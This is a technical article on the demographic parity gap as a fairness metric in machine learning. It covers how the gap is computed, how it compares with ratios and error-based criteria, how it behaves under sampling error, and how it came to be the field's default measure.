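# The demographic parity gap as the default fairness metric in machine learning

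## Predictions, groups and the idea of demographic parity

Researchers use the demographic parity gap to check whether a machine-learning model treats two groups of people equally. The gap is the difference between the shares of each group that receive a favourable decision, such as a loan or a job interview. A gap of zero means the shares are equal. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) argues for replacing the gap, but describes it as the field's de facto way to measure demographic parity. The paper also calls demographic parity the most widely recognised measure of group fairness, which is fairness judged by comparing groups rather than individuals.

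### From a person's data to a decision

Classification means guessing an unknown fact about a person from known ones. For example, a bank knows a loan applicant's income, employment and credit history, and wants to know whether the applicant will repay. A learning algorithm searches for a rule that fits the records of past borrowers, which include whether each one repaid. The bank then applies this rule, called the model or classifier, to new applicants.

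Most classifiers work in two steps. The model first turns the applicant's data into a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of repayment. The bank then grants the loan if the score is at or above a threshold.

The best threshold depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. If a bad loan costs the bank as much as a missed good one, the best rule is to lend to anyone more likely than not to repay, but the two costs are rarely equal. In *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) suppose for illustration that a default costs the lender six times what a repaid loan earns. This lender breaks even on an applicant with a 6/7 chance of repaying, so its threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.86. Applicants' scores stay the same, but fewer applicants get loans, and the drop may be larger in one group than in the other.

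The bank could also set a different threshold for each group, but it has a financial reason not to. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, explain that a single threshold gives the highest return, both overall and within each group, provided the scores are accurate and the bank weighs every applicant's gain or loss equally. Using different thresholds to equalise the groups therefore reduces the bank's return.

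### Groups, rates and parity

A sensitive attribute is the characteristic that defines the groups being compared. The law often determines which attributes count as sensitive. Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, cites European directives that cover race and ethnic origin, disability, age, religion or belief, sexual orientation, gender and nationality. Žliobaitė adds that discrimination can arise only where one outcome is better than another, as when getting a loan is better than being refused one.

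Deleting the sensitive attribute from the data does not make decisions equal. Barocas and colleagues note, for example, that visiting the website Pinterest had a small statistical correlation with being female in the United States. One visit is weak evidence of a person's gender, but a whole browsing history contains many such hints, and together they can reveal it fairly reliably. A model can therefore produce very different results for men and women without receiving gender as an input. To find out whether it does, someone has to compare its decisions for the two groups.

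A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable decision. Its base rate is the share who have the outcome that the model predicts, such as repaying a loan. The bank controls the selection rate, but the base rate depends on the applicants and can differ a good deal between groups. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives a hypothetical mortgage example in which 2,000 of 6,000 experienced workers repay on time but only 200 of 2,000 young workers do, so the base rates are 0.33 and 0.10.

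Demographic parity is the condition that the decision is statistically independent of the sensitive attribute. Independence here means that knowing one tells you nothing about the other: someone who learns that an applicant got a loan is no better placed to guess the applicant's group. With two groups and a yes-or-no decision, the condition comes down to one equation:

P(loan | group A) = P(loan | group B)

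In words, the two selection rates are equal. This condition is also called statistical parity, group fairness, equal acceptance rate and benchmarking.

Demographic parity can also be defined as the people who receive a given decision having the same demographic make-up as the population they come from, which is the definition *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) uses. Google's *Fairness*, a teaching page for developers, has an admissions example that shows both versions. A university receives 80 applications from a majority group and 20 from a minority, and it admits 16 and 4. Each group has a selection rate of 20%, and the admitted class is 80% majority, like the pool of applicants. Bargh and colleagues prove that the two versions are equivalent and point out that the version based on demographic make-up is already in official use. The Netherlands Institute for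 Human Rights calls for this check when an organisation uses profiling to choose people for closer investigation.

### A bank with 100 loans

Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from group A, 100 from group B, and enough money for 100 loans. Sixty of the applicants from A would repay, as would 40 of those from B. The bank has a perfect predictor, a model that gives a score of 1 to everyone who would repay and 0 to everyone who would not. It lends to the 100 people who score 1.

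| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Base rate | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Loans made by the perfect predictor | 60 | 40 |
| Selection rate | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Mistaken decisions | 0 | 0 |

The bank lends to exactly those applicants who would repay, but its decisions still violate demographic parity, with a gap of 0.20.

That figure equals the difference between the base rates, and the match does not depend on the round numbers. Bargh and colleagues work from an identity that holds for any classifier. The people a bank selects from a group are of two kinds, those who would repay and those who would not, so:

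selection rate = base rate × (share of repayers selected) + (1 − base rate) × (share of non-repayers selected)

A perfect predictor selects everyone who repays and no one else. The shares on the right are then 1 and 0, so each group's selection rate equals its base rate, and the gap equals the difference between the base rates.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, treat this as a serious flaw in demographic parity. The condition rules out the ideal predictor, which they say can hardly count as discriminatory, since its predictions match the actual outcomes. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that if a classifier satisfies demographic parity, the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the difference in base rates. For the bank, that means at least 20 mistaken decisions among the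 200 applicants. A group's selection rate can differ from its base rate only through mistakes, and each mistake changes the number of people selected by at most one. To make the two selection rates equal, the mistakes must close the gap between 0.60 and 0.40.

The arithmetic is correct, but the objection assumes that the 60 and the 40 are accurate and a fair basis for decisions. Mitchell and colleagues describe why someone might reject that assumption. The difference in repayment could be an error in the records, or it could be real but result from an unfair society. On either view, the perfect predictor's decisions are a poor standard of fairness, and demographic parity is meant to depart from them.

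### Criteria that need the true outcome

Hardt and colleagues proposed two conditions that the perfect predictor does satisfy. Equal opportunity requires that people who have the favourable outcome, here those who would repay, get loans at the same rate in every group. Equalized odds adds the requirement that people who would not repay also get loans at the same rate in every group.

Calibration concerns the scores rather than the decisions. A score is calibrated within groups if, in each group, the share of people with a given score who have the outcome equals that score. For instance, if the score is calibrated, 70% of the applicants from A with a score of 0.7 repay, as do 70% of those from B.

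The bank's perfect predictor meets all these conditions. It selects all 60 repayers in A and all 40 in B, which gives equal opportunity, and it selects nobody else, which gives equalized odds. It is also calibrated, because everyone with a score of 1 repays and nobody with a score of 0 does. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a score can satisfy both calibration within groups and a version of equalized odds for scores only when prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. A designer who gives up demographic parity therefore usually still has to choose between these two conditions.

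Demographic parity can also hold when these conditions fail. In Google's admissions example, the university admits 20% of each group, so parity holds. But it admits 16 of the 35 qualified majority students (46%) and 4 of the 15 qualified minority students (27%), so equal opportunity fails. One variant of the mortgage example satisfies both demographic parity and equal opportunity but fails equalized odds. The bank selects 30% of each group and 70% of the repayers in each group, but it selects 10% of the experienced workers who would not repay and about 26% of the young workers who would not.

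When base rates differ, a model that satisfies equalized odds but makes mistakes has a smaller gap than a perfect predictor. Suppose the bank with 100 loans uses a model that selects 80% of the repayers and 20% of the non-repayers in each group. By the identity above, it makes 48 + 8 = 56 loans in A and 32 + 12 = 44 in B. The gap is 0.12, compared with 0.20 for the perfect predictor, although this model makes 40 mistakes. In general, under equalized odds the gap equals the difference in base rates multiplied by the difference between the shares of repayers and non-repayers selected, which here is 0.20 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.12. The gap shrinks as the model gets worse at telling repayers from non-repayers, and it is zero when the model cannot tell them apart at all. Bargh and colleagues prove the same result: where base rates differ, only a classifier no better than chance can satisfy both equalized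 odds and demographic parity.

Checking equal opportunity, equalized odds or calibration requires knowing the true outcome, in this case who would have repaid, while checking demographic parity requires only each person's group and the decision. The bank example stipulates what all 200 applicants would have done, but a real bank learns about repayment only from the people it lends to. An applicant who never got a loan never had the chance to repay it, a problem Mitchell and colleagues call selective labels. Even for borrowers, the outcome may not be known for years, whereas an auditor can compute selection rates immediately from a list of applicants and decisions.

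The outcomes that are recorded may also be unreliable. Mitchell and colleagues note that some repayment records cover only formal lenders, and so understate how well people in immigrant communities with a tradition of informal lending have repaid their debts. In criminal justice, a new arrest is the usual stand-in for committing a crime, but the police may arrest members of one group more readily than another for the same conduct. A survey of fairness criteria, *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), recommends demographic parity where the outcome label is untrustworthy, and warns that it misleads where base rates differ. Both recommendations are sensible but hard to follow together, because an analyst estimates base rates from the same labels and, if those are untrustworthy, cannot tell from the data alone whether the base rates really differ.

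### A condition and a measure

A set of decisions either satisfies demographic parity or does not. The bank violates it by making 60 loans in A and 40 in B, and would also violate it by making 51 and 49. Almost no real model satisfies the condition exactly, so a yes or no is of little help in choosing between two models. That choice requires a number that measures how far each model is from parity.

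Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, complained that earlier work had concentrated on conditions and neglected measures. It provided ways to determine whether an algorithm was unfair, but no principled way to determine how unfair it was. Žliobaitė had similarly distinguished statistical tests, which indicate whether discrimination is present, from measures, which indicate its size. Zhao and Gordon define the condition and the measure separately. Demographic parity is independence, and the demographic parity gap is the absolute difference in selection rates, for use when exact equality does not hold.

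One can measure departures from demographic parity in several ways. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two groups' selection rates, which is 0.20 for the perfect predictor. Another measure is the smaller rate divided by the larger, which is 0.67 for the same predictor. Barocas and colleagues also mention mutual information, a quantity from information theory that measures how much one can learn about a person's group from the decision. All three measures indicate perfect equality in the same cases, but they can rank unequal models differently.

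A critic of the demographic parity gap may object to the measure or to demographic parity itself. Han and colleagues object to the measure. The gap can be calculated by comparing selection rates at a single threshold or by comparing average scores, and they show that either result can be zero while the two groups' scores follow quite different distributions. They say explicitly that they are not rejecting demographic parity. Dwork and colleagues object to demographic parity itself because selection rates can match while the treatment of individuals is plainly unfair, and Hardt and colleagues agree.

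A better measure would answer the first complaint but not the second, because the perfect predictor in the bank example departs from demographic parity however precisely one measures the departure. Mathematics and experiment can show how well the gap measures demographic parity, but whether parity is the right condition depends on what people owe one another when they give out loans or jobs, and on how much to trust the records of who repaid.

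## How the gap is computed

Papers write both versions of the demographic parity gap as ΔDP, and Han and colleagues found both in wide use. The thresholded gap is the difference between two groups' selection rates at a chosen threshold t:

thresholded gap = |share of A scoring t or more − share of B scoring t or more|

The mean-score gap compares the scores themselves and involves no threshold:

mean-score gap = |average score in A − average score in B|

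The vertical bars stand for the absolute value, the size of a number without its sign. The thresholded gap requires only the decisions, but the mean-score gap requires the scores.

Suppose a bank's model gives four applicants from group A scores of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and four from group B scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. The averages are 0.55 and 0.45, so the mean-score gap is 0.10. The thresholded gap depends on the bank's threshold. At 0.5 the bank lends to three applicants from A and two from B, a gap of 0.25. At 0.4 the gap is 0.50, and at 0.6 it is zero. At 0.8 it is 0.25 again, but B has the higher selection rate.

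### How the two gaps are related

Both gaps can be read from a graph of each group's cumulative score curve, which shows the share of the group scoring below t for every t from 0 to 1. At threshold t, applicants who score t or higher get a loan, so a group's selection rate is one minus the height of its curve. The thresholded gap at t is therefore the vertical distance between the two curves at that point.

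The mean-score gap is an area between the same curves. An applicant with a score of 0.7 would get a loan at every threshold up to 0.7 and at none above it, which is 70% of the possible thresholds. Every score can be understood in this way, as the share of thresholds at which its owner would get a loan. It follows that a group's average score equals its selection rate averaged over all thresholds. If A(t) and B(t) are the heights of the two curves, then:

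average score in A − average score in B = ∫ [B(t) − A(t)] dt, for t from 0 to 1

The right-hand side is a signed area. It counts as positive wherever A has the higher selection rate and as negative wherever B does. The mean-score gap is its absolute value. For the eight applicants, the calculation runs as follows:

| Threshold above | Up to | Loans in A | Loans in B | Rate in A − rate in B | Width | Signed area |
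|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 4 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.050 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.050 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.1 | −0.025 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.10, the mean-score gap. B's advantage at high thresholds has cancelled part of A's advantage at low ones. Averaging the thresholded gap instead means removing each minus sign before adding, so nothing cancels and the total is 0.15. In general:

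|∫ [B(t) − A(t)] dt| ≤ ∫ |B(t) − A(t)| dt

The mean-score gap can therefore never exceed the thresholded gap averaged over all thresholds. The two are equal only when one group's selection rate is at least as high as the other's at every threshold. Han and colleagues prove this inequality and propose the averaged thresholded gap as one of two replacements for ΔDP. At a single threshold, the thresholded gap can still be smaller than the mean-score gap. For the eight applicants, it is zero at a threshold of 0.6.

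By the same theorem, the two gaps are exactly equal at some threshold. The proof assumes that the thresholded gap changes continuously as the threshold moves. In that case, the gap starts at zero and must reach its own average somewhere, so it passes through the value of the mean-score gap on the way. In a finite sample, the thresholded gap moves in jumps. Among the eight applicants, it is always 0, 0.25 or 0.50, never 0.10. As the groups grow, the jumps shrink and the claim comes closer to holding.

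The mean-score gap would be the natural measure if the bank approved loans by lottery, giving an applicant with a score of 0.7 a 70% chance of a loan. The mean-score gap would then equal the expected difference in selection rates. If the bank uses a fixed threshold, the thresholded gap measures the difference in selection rates.

### Difference and ratio

The impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. A ratio of 1 means parity, and lower values mean greater inequality. Yeh et al. (2024) describe the absolute difference and the smaller-over-larger ratio as the two common ways to measure unfairness between groups. The table shows both measures for three pairs of selection rates.

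| Selection rates | Difference | Impact ratio | Extra people selected, per 1,000 in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 1% | 0.01 | 0.50 | 10 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.20 | 0.67 | 200 |
| 80% and 70% | 0.10 | 0.875 | 100 |

Judged by the difference, rates of 80% and 70% are ten times as unequal as rates of 2% and 1%. Judged by the ratio, the low rates are much the worse pair, because a member of one group is twice as likely to be successful as a member of the other. An exact formula connects the measures:

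difference = highest selection rate × (1 − impact ratio)

When few people are selected, the difference is small whatever the ratio, so a cutoff on one measure can't be converted into a fixed cutoff on the other. The four-fifths rule, a guideline from US employment law, compares the impact ratio with 0.8. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) mistakenly presents it as a cutoff of 0.2 on the difference. The two cutoffs coincide only if the more selected group has a selection rate of 100%. Selection rates of 2% and 1%, for example, fail the four-fifths rule because their ratio is 0.5, but they easily pass the 0.2 cutoff because their difference is only 0.01.

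### Signs and software defaults

Fairlearn, an open-source library that began at Microsoft, subtracts the lowest selection rate from the highest, so its result is never negative. IBM's open-source library AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) subtracts the privileged group's selection rate from the unprivileged group's and keeps the sign. Both functions work on decisions, so the result is a thresholded gap. The table shows both results for the bank with 100 loans, with A as the privileged group, and for the same bank with the two groups' results swapped.

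| | Fairlearn | AIF360 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | highest rate − lowest rate | unprivileged rate − privileged rate |
| Ratio | lowest rate ÷ highest rate | unprivileged rate ÷ privileged rate |
| A 60%, B 40% | 0.20 and 0.67 | −0.20 and 0.67 |
| A 40%, B 60% | 0.20 and 0.67 | 0.20 and 1.50 |

Fairlearn's numbers don't show when the advantage has moved from A to B, which can matter when a fairness method overcorrects. The signed gap can mislead when researchers average it over repeated experiments. If a method produces gaps of 0.05 and −0.05 in two runs, the average signed gap is zero, although neither run reached parity. The average absolute gap is 0.05.

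A signed gap also requires an agreed order of subtraction. Žliobaitė defines the "mean difference" as the general group's rate minus the protected group's, so a positive value means that the protected group does worse. AIF360 uses the same name for the opposite subtraction. The order matters for ratios too. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2023) divides the privileged group's rate by the unprivileged group's, which turns the bank's 0.67 into 1.5. A reader who expected the other convention and checked only that the ratio was above 0.8 would conclude that the bank passes.

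If a user gives the AIF360 function the true outcomes but no predictions, it defaults to returning the difference in base rates. That number describes the data, but a careless user could mistake it for the model's gap.

### More than two groups

With three or more groups, there are several differences to reduce to one number. Žliobaitė lists three ways to compare k groups: every pair (k(k − 1)/2 comparisons), each group against everyone else (k), and each group against a single reference group (k − 1). After conversations with legal experts, Žliobaitė recommends reporting the largest result. The alternative is to sum the results, weighted by group size.

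Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, a page of the library's user guide, has a small example that shows how much this choice matters. It contains 18 people in three groups. The model selects 3 of the 4 people in group a, 3 of the 6 in group b and 4 of the 8 in group c, so the selection rates are 0.75, 0.50 and 0.50. The guide gives the difference as 0.25 and the ratio as 0.67. Other ways of combining the same decisions give other differences:

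| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest rate minus lowest rate | 0.25 |
| Largest difference between a group and everyone else | 0.25 |
| Largest difference between a group and the overall rate | 0.19 |
| Average over all pairs of groups | 0.17 |
| Each group's difference from everyone else, times its share of the population; largest result | 0.06 |

Fairlearn subtracts the lowest rate from the highest by default and offers comparison with the overall rate as an option. PyTorch's *DemographicParityDifference* also uses the highest rate minus the lowest. Oracle compares each group with the rest of the population, using a ratio by default. Han and colleagues average over pairs when they extend their own measures to several groups. The calculation in the last row comes from Kearns and colleagues, whose work Ferrara and colleagues discuss. It makes the result less sensitive to chance in small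 groups, but even severe inequality barely changes the result if the group is small enough.

AIF360 requires the user to specify which groups are privileged and which are not. With the other two groups pooled, the difference is −0.25 if group a is privileged and 0.10 if group c is. The library also provides indices of inequality across all groups at once.

None of these numbers can replace the selection rates. The highest rate minus the lowest is 0.25 for the three groups above, and would still be 0.25 if group b had a rate of 0.75. *Group Fairness Metrics*, a tutorial that uses Fairlearn, prints each group's rate before computing the difference, which is a good habit.

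### Sampling error

If the model in Fairlearn's example had refused one more person in group a, all three selection rates would have been 0.50 and the gap would have been zero. When groups are small, the gap depends heavily on who happens to be in the sample.

Suppose a model selects exactly 30% of each of two large populations, so the true gap is zero, and an auditor examines 50 people from each. The standard error is the typical distance between the difference in the sample and the true one. For selection rates p and q in groups of n and m people it is:

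standard error = √[p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/m]

When both groups have a true selection rate of 0.30 and an audit samples 50 people from each, the standard error of the difference between the observed rates is about 0.09. Over many audits, the positive and negative differences average out to zero. The absolute gap cannot be negative, so its average is about 0.07, and in roughly a third of audits it is 0.10 or more. The absolute gap is therefore biased upwards, meaning that its average is higher than the true gap of zero.

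| People in each group | Standard error | Average absolute gap when the true gap is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.092 | 0.073 |
| 200 | 0.046 | 0.037 |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| 5,000 | 0.009 | 0.007 |

The smaller group largely determines the error. Raising one group from 50 people to 5,000 while the other stays at 50 lowers the standard error only from 0.092 to 0.065. The bias also depends on the true gap. If the true rates are 40% and 20%, groups of 50 still produce noisy results, but the sample difference rarely changes sign and the upward bias is below 0.001. The bias is therefore worst for models close to parity, which fairness methods try to produce.

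The gap caused by sampling noise grows with the number of groups, because the highest and lowest of many noisy rates lie further apart than two noisy rates do. When each group has 50 people and a true selection rate of 30%, the highest observed rate exceeds the lowest by about 0.15 on average with five groups and by about 0.20 with ten. The gap with ten groups is as large as that of the bank's perfect predictor.

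### Correcting the upward bias

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied six ways of summarising differences between groups, including highest minus lowest. They simulated 5,000 people, divided into 5 to 150 equal-sized groups with known true rates. All six summaries overstated the true differences on average, and the error grew with the number of groups. A company that compared a model's results across 40 languages and 15 age bands could therefore conclude that language was the bigger problem only because it had more, smaller groups.

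Lum and colleagues correct the variance of the groups' rates, a measure of how widely the rates are spread. On average, the variance in a sample equals the true variance plus the average squared standard error of the individual rates. They estimate the standard errors from the data and subtract that second part. With two groups, this means subtracting the squared standard error of the difference from the squared gap. If a model selects 18 of 50 people in one group and 13 of 50 in the other, the gap is 0.10 and the standard error is 0.092. The corrected squared gap is about 0.0015, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.04. When the subtraction gives a negative number, they replace it with zero.

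A corrected estimate still needs a measure of its uncertainty. A common method is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the existing data, recalculates the estimate for each, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Lum and colleagues show that this fails badly here because each new sample adds a second round of chance variation to the one already in the data, and the correction removes only one of the two. They tested the method on 100 groups of 50 people with identical true rates. In 1,000 trials, the bootstrap range never contained the true variance, with or without the correction. A "double-corrected" version, which subtracts both rounds of variation, contained it in 99.7% of trials. When the true rates differed, the range contained the true variance in 15.4% of trials without correction, 67.6% with the single correction and 94.9% with the double correction.

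They then trained a model on Adult, a set of 48,842 records from the 1994 US census that researchers use to predict who earns more than $50,000. The oldest of eight age groups made up 0.1% of the test data, or about 15 people. The uncorrected analysis found clear differences by age and race in the share of high earners whom the model correctly identified, but the double-corrected ranges for those differences included zero. The correction affected selection rates less, probably because a selection rate uses everyone in a group, while the other measure uses only the group's high earners.

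### Confidence intervals

For a single pair of groups, a simpler remedy is to report the signed difference with a 95% confidence interval, which extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. For the model that selected 18 and 13 people out of 50, the interval runs from −0.08 to 0.28. The data are therefore consistent with parity, a large advantage for the first group, or a modest advantage for the second.

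This formula works poorly in small groups. If a model selects none of the eight people in a group, the estimated standard error of that group's rate is zero. A bootstrap interval also has zero width, because every resample contains nobody selected. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes bootstrap intervals as unreliable for extremely small samples. The Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions, gives a range of 0 to about 0.32 for this group. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for analysing a model's performance by group, uses the Wilson interval for simple rates such as accuracy.

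Ferrara and colleagues compare each group with everyone else and count the people selected and refused on each side. If all four counts are at least 30, they use the standard interval. Otherwise they use a Bayesian interval, which starts from a neutral assumption about the rates and updates it with the data. They also calculate the minimum group size for a useful audit. If a model refuses 90% of the population, a group needs at least 35 members for the test to show that it is at a disadvantage, even if the model refuses all of them.

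One study compared its own test for unfairness with a fixed cutoff of 0.1 for the gap, using 20 random divisions of the data from Adult and from COMPAS, a set of records about US criminal defendants. For one small group in COMPAS, the cutoff indicated unfairness in about half of the divisions, while the test gave the same answer in all of them. For one large group in Adult, the test detected a gap that was below the cutoff.

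However, their proposal goes beyond reporting intervals and defines a violation of parity as a gap that the test can distinguish from zero. This definition conflates the size of a gap with the strength of the evidence for it. Žliobaitė had already warned that a significant result can reflect a trivial difference, and that an insignificant one does not prove the absence of discrimination. With selection rates near 30% and about 16,000 people in each group, a gap of 0.01 is enough for a violation. But if the model refuses 90% of a population, its treatment of a group of ten can never count as a violation against them, even if it refuses all ten. Reporting the interval avoids this problem because it shows both the size of the gap and the uncertainty.

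Testing many groups also creates false alarms. An auditor who tests 40 groups that a model treats equally should expect about two significant results by chance at the usual 5% level. Fairlearn warns users about this and recommends statistical corrections for multiple tests. In 2022 Lum and colleagues noted that the library did not quantify uncertainty. Fairlearn has since added bootstrap intervals for each group's results, but its function for the demographic parity difference still returns one number.

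*Fairness Theatre* (2026), an evaluation of fairness methods for a vendor's early warning system, shows how wide the intervals are in practice. Its test data included 42 people of unknown gender. The original model gave a positive prediction to 15 of them, a rate of 0.36 with an interval from 0.21 to 0.50. After one of the fairness methods was applied, the rate was 0.55 (0.40 to 0.69). Because both rates come from the same 42 people, a proper test of whether the method had an effect would compare the two predictions for each person rather than check whether the intervals overlap.

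Those intervals treat the model as fixed, so they leave out the variation that would come from retraining it on other data. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) replaces the model's predictions with the actual relationship between people's characteristics and their outcomes, and derives a confidence interval for the resulting gap. That interval describes the population the data came from, so a bank could use it to learn about a disparity before training a model to make decisions.

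## Why the difference became the default

Researchers began to measure discrimination as a difference in selection rates when so few people worked on fairness in machine learning that a handful of authors could set a convention. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2017), in *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*, credit Pedreschi and colleagues with starting the field in 2008. According to Žliobaitė, the same group used this measure in 2009. Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, found fewer than ten papers a year from 2009 to 2016 on reducing bias in classifiers.

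### The first justifications

In *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification*, Calders and Verwer (2010) wanted a classifier whose decisions were independent of a sensitive attribute. They measured progress with a discrimination score, which Kamishima and colleagues define as the unprotected group's selection rate minus the protected group's. This is the signed version of the thresholded gap, so a score of zero means demographic parity. Calders and Verwer could therefore adjust a model in small steps and stop when the score reached zero.

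The paper was written with records of biased decisions in mind, such as past hiring that favoured men, which was a reason to prefer a measure that ignores the recorded outcomes. The paper was influential, and TU Delft's *Test of Time Award for CYS paper* (2020) reports that it won a prize ten years after publication.

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, used the same measure and explained why. They illustrate it with ten job applicants:

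| Sex | Ethnicity | Highest degree | Job type | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Native | High school | Board | Yes |
| Man | Native | University | Board | Yes |
| Man | Native | High school | Board | Yes |
| Man | Non-native | High school | Healthcare | Yes |
| Man | Non-native | University | Healthcare | No |
| Woman | Non-native | University | Education | No |
| Woman | Native | High school | Education | No |
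| Woman | Native | None | Healthcare | Yes |
| Woman | Non-native | University | Education | No |
| Woman | Native | High school | Board | Yes |

Four of the five men and two of the five women were successful, so the discrimination is 4/5 − 2/5 = 40%. Kamiran and Calders describe a woman as 40% less likely to be accepted "in absolute numbers", meaning 40 percentage points. In relative terms, a woman was half as likely as a man to be accepted.

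Their argument for subtracting starts from a statistical test. A researcher who suspects sex discrimination would normally compare the two acceptance rates with a two-sample t-test, which calculates:

test statistic = (men's rate − women's rate) ÷ standard error

The statistic grows with the amount of data, so it is a poor measure of how severe the discrimination is. For the ten applicants it is about 1.3, too low to rule out chance. For 500 men and 500 women with the same acceptance rates it would be about 14, although the women would be no worse off. Kamiran and Calders measured severity by the numerator, the difference in acceptance rates, which is 0.40 in both cases.

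They wrote that similar arguments would also support a ratio, or a measure of how much information the decision carries about a person's group. They chose the difference because it made statistical sense and had a "clear and intuitive meaning". They also assumed that there was plenty of data and that no selection rate was extreme. The second assumption excludes cases such as selection rates of 2% and 1%, where the difference looks negligible but the ratio is two to one.

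The difference also leaves out which types of job the ten applicants applied for. All four people who applied for board positions were accepted, including the only woman. In healthcare, the one woman and one of the two men were accepted. All three applicants for education jobs were women, and all three were refused. Men did no better than women in any type of job where both applied, so the whole gap of 40 points comes from which jobs men and women applied for. That might clear the employer, or it might mean that someone steered women towards jobs that were not really open, but the difference is the same in both cases.

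### Žliobaitė's comparison of the measures

In a 2015 survey, Žliobaitė described the difference as the most popular measure in early work and tested it against other measures on simulated data with a known amount of discrimination.

Each simulated dataset had 10,000 people with random scores and random group membership. To create discrimination at level d, Žliobaitė picked a share d of the people at random and reassigned their groups so that, within this share, the general group held all the highest scores and the protected group all the lowest. The favourable decision then went to a fixed proportion of the whole population, those with the highest scores. At d = 0, group and decision were unrelated, and at d = 1, every member of the general group outranked every member of the protected group. The simulation varied the size of the protected group and the proportion of favourable decisions,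 with 100 runs for each setting, and a good measure would return d in every run.

The ratios did badly because they change with group sizes and the overall rate of favourable decisions, even when the difference in selection rates, d, stays the same. Suppose d is 0.10. If the groups are the same size and half of all decisions are favourable, the selection rates are 55% and 45%, and the impact ratio is 0.82. If 90% of people are in the protected group and 10% of decisions are favourable, the rates are 19% and 9%, and the ratio is 0.47. Ratios are also lopsided, since 0.5 and 2 describe the same disparity in opposite directions but are not equally far from 1.

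Žliobaitė advised against ratios, especially for comparing many methods, because they are hard to interpret and can mislead. This objection is fair for a column of results in a research paper but less convincing for a single decision. At rates of 19% and 9%, a member of the general group is about twice as likely to succeed, and the person with the lower chance may care more about that than about the ten-point difference.

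Mutual information, the measure from information theory, also performed poorly. It understated moderate discrimination and did not indicate which group was worse off.

The plain difference followed the right trend, but its size depended heavily on the balance of the data. Žliobaitė preferred a normalised difference, which divides the plain one by the largest value it could take:

normalised difference = (general group's rate − protected group's rate) ÷ d_max

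d_max = the smaller of:

- share of decisions that are favourable ÷ share of people in the general group
- share of decisions that are unfavourable ÷ share of people in the protected group

A bank that wanted the largest possible gap, d_max, would give loans to the general group first. If the loans run out before everyone in that group has one, the protected group gets none, and the gap is the general group's selection rate, the first quantity. If there are loans left over, all the refusals fall on the protected group, and the gap is that group's refusal rate, the second quantity.

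Now suppose the bank has 1,000 applicants, of whom 900 belong to the protected group, and makes 900 loans. At its most discriminatory, it lends to all 100 people in the general group and to 800 of the other 900. The selection rates are 100% and 88.9%, so the plain difference is only 0.11. That is the largest difference possible in this case, so the normalised difference is 0.11 ÷ 0.11 = 1, its maximum. The table gives the largest possible plain difference in this and other cases.

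| Share of people in the protected group | Share of decisions that are favourable | Largest possible plain difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.20 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.11 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.11 |
| 90% | 10% | 1.00 |

A cutoff of 0.2 on the plain difference could never flag the bank with 900 loans, however much it discriminated. Its impact ratio of 0.89 would not flag it either.

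The effect also appears in real data. Men make up about two-thirds of the records in Adult, and about 30% of the men and 11% of the women earn more than $50,000. A model that selected people at those rates would have a plain difference of 0.19, which sounds moderate. But the largest possible difference at that overall selection rate is about 0.36, so the normalised difference would be a little over 0.5.

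Even so, the simulation is weaker evidence for the normalised difference than it first appears. The measure performed best because its formula matches the definition of discrimination used in the simulation. Sorting a share d of the population produces, on average, a gap of d times the largest possible gap, so dividing by the largest possible gap must return d on average.

The small plain difference in the bank's case is also defensible. If the bank had chosen at random, it would have refused about 10 people in the general group and 90 in the protected group. By discriminating as much as possible, it moved 10 refusals from the general group to the protected group. The plain difference is small because this left the protected group only slightly worse off, while the normalised difference is large because the bank discriminated as much as it could. An investigator looking for prejudice would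 want the normalised difference, but the plain one is a better measure of how much worse off the protected group is.

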